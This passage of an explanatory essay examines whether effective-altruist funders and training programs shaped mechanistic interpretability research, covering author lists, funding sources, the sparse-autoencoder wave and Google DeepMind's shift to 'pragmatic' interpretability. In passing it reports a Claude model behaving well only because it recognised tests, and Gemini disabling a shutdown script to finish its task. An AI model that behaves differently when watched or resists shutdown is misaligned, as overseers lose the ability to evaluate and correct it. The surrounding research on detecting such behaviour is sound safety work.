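Neither list is a sample of the field, so this table doesn't establish that the field moved away from its first funders in less than two years. People who organize a large review invite colleagues and others whose work they know, so each list partly reflects where its organizer worked. Sharkey's list includes six people from Apollo, and Barez's includes 12 from Oxford or Martian. Leaving those people out narrows the gap under both rules, as the last two rows show. It also leaves only 15 people on the second list, so reclassifying one author changes that list's percentage by 7 points.

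The two groups also had different tasks. Sharkey's brought together people working on the problems it described, while Barez's survey starts with neural-network research from the 1960s, so academics who know that history were more useful for it. Only Biderman and Mor Geva are on both lists. The contrast does show that about 30 specialists can be assembled almost entirely from employers without EA funding, which would have been harder in 2021 under the narrow cultural definition. Finding a trend would require choosing authors by the same method each year, for example from every paper accepted at the same workshop.

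### The other money

Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay for their own interpretability teams and do not publish what they spend. Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in 2024, gives some idea of the scale. Training it took about 15 percent as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B, one of the language models it was made for, and few grants in this field would cover a project of that size.

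If a researcher at a large laboratory costs $1 million a year, including computing, which is a guess, a team of ten would spend $10 million a year. That is nearly as much as the low estimate of Open Philanthropy's total giving for interpretability between 2021 and 2026. Anthropic's 40 people would spend $40 million a year, which is close to the high estimate.

Outside the laboratories, the main public amounts are as follows.

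| Source | Amount and date | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Martian's investors | $9 million, November 2023, and an undisclosed sum from Accenture in 2024 | The whole company |
| OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | $10 million, December 2023 | Alignment grants, including some for interpretability |
| US National Science Foundation | $9 million, 2024 | Shared infrastructure for inspecting large models |
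| Goodfire's investors | $7 million in August 2024, $50 million in April 2025, $150 million in February 2026 | The whole company |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million, February 2025 | 27 projects in AI safety |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners | £15 million in July 2025, £27 million by February 2026 | Alignment grants, including some for interpretability |

The National Science Foundation's award pays for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau leads at Northeastern. University researchers often can't study large open models because they lack the computers to run them. The service runs these models on shared machines. Researchers send in short programs that read or change chosen activations, and get back only the results. Many experiments can therefore use the same copy of a model. The award is about five times the $1.77 million Bau's lab received in three later Open Philanthropy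 grants, so Northeastern fails the strict test.

The UK AI Security Institute also employs its own researchers to study the internals of models. The initial partners in its grant fund, the Alignment Project, included Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic. Taxpayers supplied much of the money and an EA-linked company supplied some, so the fund as a whole can't be classed as either government or EA money.

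Goodfire is a different kind of mixed case. Conventional venture firms led all three of its funding rounds: Lightspeed, then Menlo Ventures, then B Capital. Anthropic reportedly put about $1 million into the second round, which is 2 percent of that round and half a percent of the $207 million Goodfire has raised. Under the wide rule, this investment makes all of Goodfire's staff EA-linked, although the other 99.5 percent of the funding is a much better guide to what the company depends on.

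OpenAI had a link to effective altruism through its board until November 2023, when the last two directors with clear ties to the movement left. The company announced its grant program a few weeks later.

Goodfire alone has raised $207 million, about five times the high estimate of Open Philanthropy's interpretability grants. The two sums are not directly comparable, because a company's investors also pay for sales, products and years of future work. Most of Goodfire's money also arrived after researchers had shown that they could produce methods worth selling. In 2021 and 2022, someone who wanted to study circuits outside a large company had far fewer places to ask for money, and Open Philanthropy's grants were among the largest available. By 2026, EA-linked grants clearly make up a minority of the field's money, but their exact share is unknown because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI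 have not disclosed their budgets.

### Three claims that people run together

People who say that effective altruists dominate interpretability may mean that most researchers came through the movement's channels, that most work at EA-linked organizations, or that most hold effective-altruist views. A researcher can easily fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. Conmy came through the movement's channels but works at Google DeepMind. Joshua Batson works at Anthropic but came from the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical research institute. Neither career shows whether the person holds effective-altruist views.

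The claim about channels has the best support, at least for newcomers. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS as a key point of entry for people who come to interpretability from outside machine learning, and credit the mechanistic community with much of the growth in interpretability research. MATS may not be the usual route for everyone, though, since doctoral students in machine learning can start in their own departments. At least ten of the 29 people who wrote the open-problems review (34 percent) had worked at Anthropic or Redwood or had been MATS scholars by the time it appeared in a journal, but such people are over-represented on that list.

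To test this claim properly, someone would need a list of researchers chosen without regard to background, such as everyone with a paper at the three mechanistic interpretability workshops or at BlackboxNLP over the same years. They could then check the names against MATS's scholars, grant records and past employers. They would also need to check whether each person was already in the field before receiving funding or training. Bau, for example, had studied the units inside image networks for years before his first Open Philanthropy grant, so the money helped an established scientist rather than bringing him into the field. Counting him the same way as someone who learned the subject at ARENA would exaggerate the channels' effect.

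Testing the claim about employers requires each organization's headcount and sources of income, year by year. American nonprofits file public tax returns that show their total donations, though the public versions usually omit donors' names. Companies disclose even less about how they fund a particular team. It would help to list Anthropic's headcount separately, because readers disagree about whether it belongs in the count, and including it can change the result more than including all the small nonprofits combined.

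The claim about views has the least evidence. The most relevant survey is reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). About 125 alignment researchers answered it, and the same team surveyed effective altruists separately. The two groups overlapped, and the team was reluctant to exclude people from either, so it asked everyone how involved they were in alignment work.

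The survey covers alignment research in general. If a fifth of the respondents worked on interpretability, as in the 2025 headcount, that would be about 25 people. Even a random sample of 25 can be off by 20 percentage points, and this one wasn't random, because people chose whether to respond. The survey also leaves out interpretability researchers who don't think of their work as alignment, who are probably the least likely to be effective altruists.

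A better survey would invite a random sample from the same list of workshop authors. It would ask whether they consider themselves effective altruists, and separately whether concern about AI risk led them to the subject, since many would answer yes only to the second. The answers would have to be confidential, because some researchers may prefer not to use the label in public, while others may stress it when they apply to funders who share their concerns.

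## Did the funders and training programs shape what researchers studied?

Counting people and money can't show whether the funders changed the field's agenda, because a researcher who takes an EA-linked grant might have studied the same thing without it. The timing of changes in research is more informative. Sparse autoencoders became the field's favourite method within about a year of Anthropic's 2023 paper on them, and lost much of that standing in 2025. Researchers at the large companies did most to bring about both changes, and the funders and training programs mostly followed or changed direction at about the same time.

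### Three ways to influence an agenda

If Open Philanthropy prefers one kind of project, people who want to do another will find it harder to get funding, and some will change their plans before they apply. Showing this would require comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed, to see whether the unsuccessful ones dropped their topics. Outsiders can't do this because Open Philanthropy names only the winners. They can check whether people start working on a topic soon after a call for proposals mentions it, but that is much weaker evidence.

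Someone who has just spent a week of a course finding circuits in GPT-2 small will probably use the same tools in a first project. If so, the first papers of people who took a course should differ from those of similar people who didn't, and the difference should change when the curriculum does. ARENA has unintentionally set up a test of this by leaving sparse autoencoders off its list of topics for autumn 2026. Fewer people from that run than from the spring run should go on to use them. Each run has fewer than 30 or so people, so only a large difference would be detectable.

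Newcomers also imitate laboratories they admire. If imitation shaped what they studied, papers on a subject should cluster soon after a laboratory's result, and some should come from people who had neither a grant nor a place in a training program. Imitation alone is not a sign of EA influence, since people copy good results from anywhere. It matters here because people copied Anthropic most, and EA-linked investors provided most of its funding in its first two years.

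### A community that arrived from outside

The case that funders and training programs influenced research rests partly on how the mechanistic interpretability community formed. Many of its members were new to natural language processing. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because a better understanding of models might help companies build more powerful ones. Many established researchers did not know this community was growing, and the newcomers may have assumed that those researchers were absent from the forums because they were not interested.

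The newcomers repeated much earlier work. Popular guides started their accounts of the literature in 2021 or 2022. Nanda's guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. When mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences, members of the older community complained in public. Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing. Yonatan Belinkov wrote in 2023 that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of work on its subject, including better baselines.

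The separation may have made interpretability researchers slower to learn from earlier work on probing. By 2019, researchers in language processing knew that a probe could appear to find more linguistic information in random embeddings than in trained ones, so a probe's accuracy meant little without a baseline. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders learned a similar lesson about their own method in 2025, after the field had spent more than a year building larger and better versions.

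The established researchers began to adopt the newcomers' label. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain, with some irony, that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and student societies at several elite universities offer free pizza at discussions of existential risk and interpretability. They also cite Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who noticed that people who had not yet started a doctorate were the most excited about mechanistic interpretability. A professor who wants good students therefore has a reason to use the term even if she never applies for a grant.

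Although the label was new, Saphra and Wiegreffe think the newcomers' methods and goals directly continued the older field's work. Members of the older community still make more use of linguistics and of automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, while mechanistic researchers have been more interested in circuits and in how abilities appear during training. Money and student demand clearly affected who joined, where they published and what they called their work, but that is only indirect evidence about which questions they asked.

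### The rush to sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders make a better test because one can put the papers, grants and courses in order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | Open Philanthropy publishes Olah's text, which asks whether one can unfold a network into a larger one with one meaning per neuron |
| September 2022 | Anthropic publishes *Toy Models of Superposition* |
| May and July 2023 | Anthropic posts informal updates on dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders |
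| September 2023 | Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues publish their MATS project on sparse autoencoders |
| October 2023 | Anthropic publishes *Towards Monosemanticity* |
| Winter 2023–24 | Nanda lectures his MATS trainees on the method |
| 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Apollo Research and others release follow-up work |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy's second call asks for ways around the method's weaknesses |
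| March 2025 | Google DeepMind's team reports that simple probes do better, and gives the method lower priority |

Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 follow-ups to *Towards Monosemanticity*, all from 2024. Five came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which did not need grants. At least three of the other six had EA-linked support. Those three came from Nora Belrose's team at EleutherAI, from Apollo, and from a group at MATS under Nanda. Belrose's grant, from around 2023, funded her team's research in general, so it helped make her autoencoders possible but did not require them.

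Imitation best explains this pattern. The method was not new. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite 2018 work on sparse representations of language, and Barez and colleagues trace the idea to 1990s research on sparse coding. People could have tried it on language models much earlier, and a few did without much success. Then a well-known laboratory got a striking result, and within months researchers at competing laboratories were also training autoencoders, without needing a funder to suggest it.

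The funders played a smaller part in the wave of autoencoder research. MATS supported Cunningham's project before Anthropic had published its result. Olah's question about unfolding networks had reached every applicant to the 2021 call for proposals, although he would surely have pursued it at Anthropic anyway. ARENA's autoencoder exercises came later and follow Anthropic's papers, so at least that part of the course was a response to the research and could only have helped sustain the wave.

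The programs were also responding to what newcomers wanted. MATS planned to reduce interpretability's share of its places for summer 2024 while interpretability was still the most popular subject among applicants. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches courses on AI safety in France, puts interpretability early in his seminar because he has found that even a rough introduction to it holds students' attention better than a carefully prepared session on the risks of AI. If students are this keen before anyone offers them a grant, the subject's own appeal must explain some of the growth that seems to come from funding.

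### Criticism from within

In August 2023, two months before the autoencoder wave, Segerie also published the best-known attack on the field's priorities, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023). It went through 20 ways in which Nanda had suggested that interpretability might reduce the risks from AI, and rejected most of them. Segerie's main objection was that nearly any practical goal could probably be reached more easily without interpretability. If a laboratory announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, he wrote, it would most likely have done so with ordinary prompts.

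Segerie was especially doubtful about "enumerative safety", the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognize a gun. A model's awareness of its own situation might consist of harmless parts, such as knowing the date and what its users need, and removing them would make the model a worse product. Finding every feature would therefore not show whether the whole system was dangerous, and Segerie did not think Anthropic's early updates on dictionary learning had resolved this problem.

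He also questioned whether interpretability could predict anything. Researchers often give induction heads as an example, because models acquire them suddenly in training. But the sudden improvement is visible in the model's loss, and the circuit only explains it afterwards.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, disagreed strongly in a comment on Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before understanding it, and that interpretability was the best hope for a principled understanding of deep learning. He conceded that too many junior researchers were probably choosing the subject. Another writer, in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, found Segerie's post largely well argued but rejected its conclusion.

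Sparse autoencoders have since worked much better than Segerie expected, and he no longer rules out enumerative safety, though he still sees serious problems with it. He still thinks too many newcomers went into interpretability, and he is glad that ARENA and MATS now teach a wider range of subjects.

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change of direction in late 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the outcome was foreseeable. He said he had been sceptical for years and had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. He thought the community had followed one approach for so long because of a "genius worship culture" around Olah, whom he called a close friend of the community's inner circle.

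Many readers disagreed, and Hendrycks added a note saying he was surprised by how many. One replied that a few people do contribute far more than others, and that a community should be able to recognize them. Another thought the charge was fair but applied to society in general. Hendrycks offered no evidence that people had deferred to Olah rather than been convinced by his results. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because, in both cases, many people work on whatever Olah's team has just published.

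Segerie and Hendrycks both had ties to effective altruism. Segerie thanked Nanda for comments on his draft, and Open Philanthropy had funded Hendrycks's organization. People who depended on the same funders could evidently criticize the most popular research program in public, and Redwood abandoned that program without losing its support. This makes it hard to believe that the funders enforced an agenda. But both critics complained that too many people had made the same choice, and their freedom to complain does not show that those people had chosen for good reasons.

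### Google DeepMind tests the method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran the most damaging test of sparse autoencoders, though it had put as much work into them as almost anyone. It had released the Gemma Scope collection in 2024 and spent much of that year improving the method. Nobody knows which features a model truly has, so the team couldn't check directly whether an autoencoder had found them. In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead tested whether autoencoders helped with a task that matters for other reasons, as a big advance should.

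They chose the task of recognizing prompts in which the user wants something harmful. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text that tries to trick a model into complying. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, for example because they asked the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. The usual tool for such a task is a linear probe. It takes the activations h from one layer of the model, here Gemma 2 9B, and computes

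score = w · h + b

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that harmful prompts get higher scores. The autoencoder version replaces h with the list of feature values z and allows only k of the weights to differ from zero.

The team expected the autoencoder version to handle unfamiliar prompts better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns from its training data. To test this, the researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, checked them on another 1,014 of the same kind, and then tried them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with new jailbreaks. They measured how often a probe rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect probe would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

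The linear probe scored 1.0 on both sets of familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training data. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts it did distinctly worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

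Part of the problem was that the autoencoders had lost information. The researchers trained another linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of h. Compared with the probe trained on h itself, it scored less than 0.001 lower on the training prompts but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar ones.

Autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt responded to question marks, because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team removed this and similar flaws before comparing the probes. Removing them also helped the linear probe, so the comparison is slightly unfair to autoencoders.

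Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could also detect such flaws. They compared the two kinds of probe on many more datasets, and autoencoders rarely did better, mainly when many training labels were wrong. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that they really wanted autoencoders to win, but that promising results kept disappearing when they looked for a stronger baseline.

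Neither study proves that autoencoders are useless. Smith and colleagues admit that a model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do badly on their task. Anthropic's researchers had found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology. The two studies share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, so they are not fully independent. But other groups had got disappointing results when they used autoencoders to steer models or to make them forget dangerous knowledge. Smith and colleagues thought a real breakthrough should not need such a long search for a convincing use.

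The eight authors, who included Nanda, Arthur Conmy and ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, decided to give the method lower priority and guessed that the field had invested too much in it. Some of the people who had done most to teach interpretability to newcomers were also among the first to test researchers' favourite tool properly and publish the result.

### The "pragmatic" turn

In early December 2025 the same team gave up its larger goal of almost completely reverse-engineering networks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gave an example from Anthropic as a main reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but only because it was very good at recognizing when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers measured the difference between its activations on prompts that described a test and on prompts that described a real user.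 When they subtracted that difference while the model ran, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time.

This didn't require circuits, autoencoders or a full account of how the model worked. It did require a model that could recognize tests, and no such model existed a few years earlier. Nanda argued that researchers can now observe many of the behaviours they used to speculate about, so they can find out much sooner whether a method helps.

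His other reason was his team's experience with autoencoders. For the first half of 2024, the team had tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately, and he did not think he had learned much. The team learned more once it asked what the method could be used for. Autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

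The team now starts with a long-term goal, such as keeping future models from detecting that they are being tested. It then picks a task on current models that should track progress towards that goal, and tries the simplest methods first. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after two weeks whether it has led to anything they can confirm on such a task.

One investigation, which needed no interpretability tools, looked at why Gemini, Google's language model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated clearly that shutting down came first, Gemini always complied. The team concedes that its new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability and does not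 much care what it is called.

Some critics think this gives up too much. The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that understanding a model and improving a measured result are separate aims, and that the second will crowd out the first because it is easier to see. Researchers who study a model's internals would have to compete with people who only write prompts, which is less work. They might drop research that was teaching them something because it did not improve a number. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay hosted by Stanford, points out that biologists face much harder systems than neural networks and are not discouraged.

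Ngo objected to the reasoning behind the change, which he called "quite EA-flavored." He thinks people who must explain in advance how their work will help are unlikely to make great discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have given such an explanation. He wondered whether the growing prominence of effective altruism had steered his generation of AI safety researchers away from fundamental science. He added that the full story was probably more complicated, and that pragmatic interpretability was more principled than much of the work he had in mind. One person replied that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements.

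Ngo's suggestion deserves more attention than it got, because it describes a kind of influence that grant records don't show. A habit of asking what each project will achieve could affect every choice a researcher makes, even at a company that takes no grants. But the habit is also common in engineering and corporate research, so Google DeepMind's team could easily have acquired it elsewhere. And for several years people with the same habit defended ambitious reverse engineering, which suggests that it affects how researchers justify their topics more than which topics they choose.

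### Did the funders lead or follow?

In 2021, Open Philanthropy followed a research agenda that Olah already had. It asked him to describe the agenda, and its funding then helped other people work on it.

The order is less clear in 2025. Going by dates alone, the funder moved first. Open Philanthropy's second call, which favoured practical uses over understanding for its own sake, came out in February, a month before Google DeepMind's negative results and ten months before the pragmatic turn.

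The call probably didn't cause what followed, though. Google pays its own researchers, and their experiments must have been well under way by February. The funder's guide to the call already mentioned an unsuccessful use of autoencoders, so the funder was responding to researchers' evidence. Nanda's team named researchers and no grantmakers in its list of people who had made its case earlier. Four of them (Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt, Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt) had worked on Redwood's interpretability papers.

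Open Philanthropy may therefore have influenced the turn unintentionally. Its general support paid for Redwood to test its own explanations, with disappointing results, and Redwood's leaders then spent years arguing for practical comparisons. Most likely, grantmakers and researchers read the same results, talked to many of the same people, and reached similar conclusions within a few months of each other.

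The funder's influence also had limits. The 2025 call discouraged most applicants from designing more transparent kinds of language model. Researchers elsewhere worked on them anyway, and Barez and colleagues describe several such designs, including OpenAI's models in which most of the weights are zero. An independent researcher with six months of savings can't ignore a funder's list as easily as a company can, so a call or a grantmaker's advice may well decide what that researcher studies.

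### Six directions in 2026

By November 2026, Barez and colleagues could sort the field's research into six orientations, each with its own goals and assumptions.

| Orientation | What researchers want | How they go about it |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Progress on tasks that should make future models safer | Steering, probes, prompting and monitoring of written reasoning |
| Ambitious | A complete account of how a model computes | Features and circuits, judged by increasingly strict measures |
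| Developmental | A mathematical account of how abilities form | Singular learning theory and comparison of saved stages of training |
| Across time | Early prediction and prevention of bad behaviour | Forecasts during training and changes to the training data |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves accurately | Training models to report on their own workings, with independent checks |
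| Automated | Interpretation at a larger scale | AI systems that do part of the research |

Olah's 2021 text fits the ambitious orientation well and most of the others poorly. Five years later, the field is more varied than one would expect if the funders' first preferences had fixed its direction. But EA-linked money evidently helped to diversify the agenda after helping to concentrate it, so the variety isn't evidence of independence from the funders. Timaeus, a leading group in developmental interpretability, and EleutherAI, which has promoted interpretability across time, have both received Open Philanthropy grants.

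The table may also make the field look more evenly divided than it is. Barez and colleagues do not count the people or money in each orientation, so most researchers could be working in just one or two. The categories also overlap. A probe that gives early warning of trouble during training could count as pragmatic or as interpretability across time. Researchers in the ambitious orientation have taken up the demand for measurable progress too. One of their tests for circuits is causal scrubbing, which Redwood itself no longer works on.

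### Shared beliefs about AI risk

Grantmakers and researchers may have chosen the same topics because both worried that a future model might deceive its developers, and so wanted to be able to look inside it. If so, the grants paid for more of the work without changing its direction.

This explains quite a lot. Safety researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took up the same subjects without needing grants. The same explanation may even account for some of the enthusiasm for autoencoders, though the timing makes much more sense as a response to Anthropic's result. People who feared hidden deception wanted a method that might reveal something nobody had thought to look for, and a probe finds only what its designer is looking for. But they had the same fear in 2021, two years before the rush to autoencoders began.

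The effects of researchers' beliefs and of funding are also hard to separate, because MATS selected partly for concern about AI risk. One way to separate them is to look at people who entered the field before this funding began, such as David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov. Open Philanthropy's grants supported them in much the same kind of work as before.

A mentor's interests probably influence what newcomers study more than the grant or the newcomers' own beliefs do. Nanda's trainees in the winter of 2023–24 learned about sparse autoencoders, but by 2026 a scholar in his stream could spend a whole project reading a model's written reasoning. Nanda had changed his mind about what was worth studying, though the two groups may have worried about AI for exactly the same reasons.
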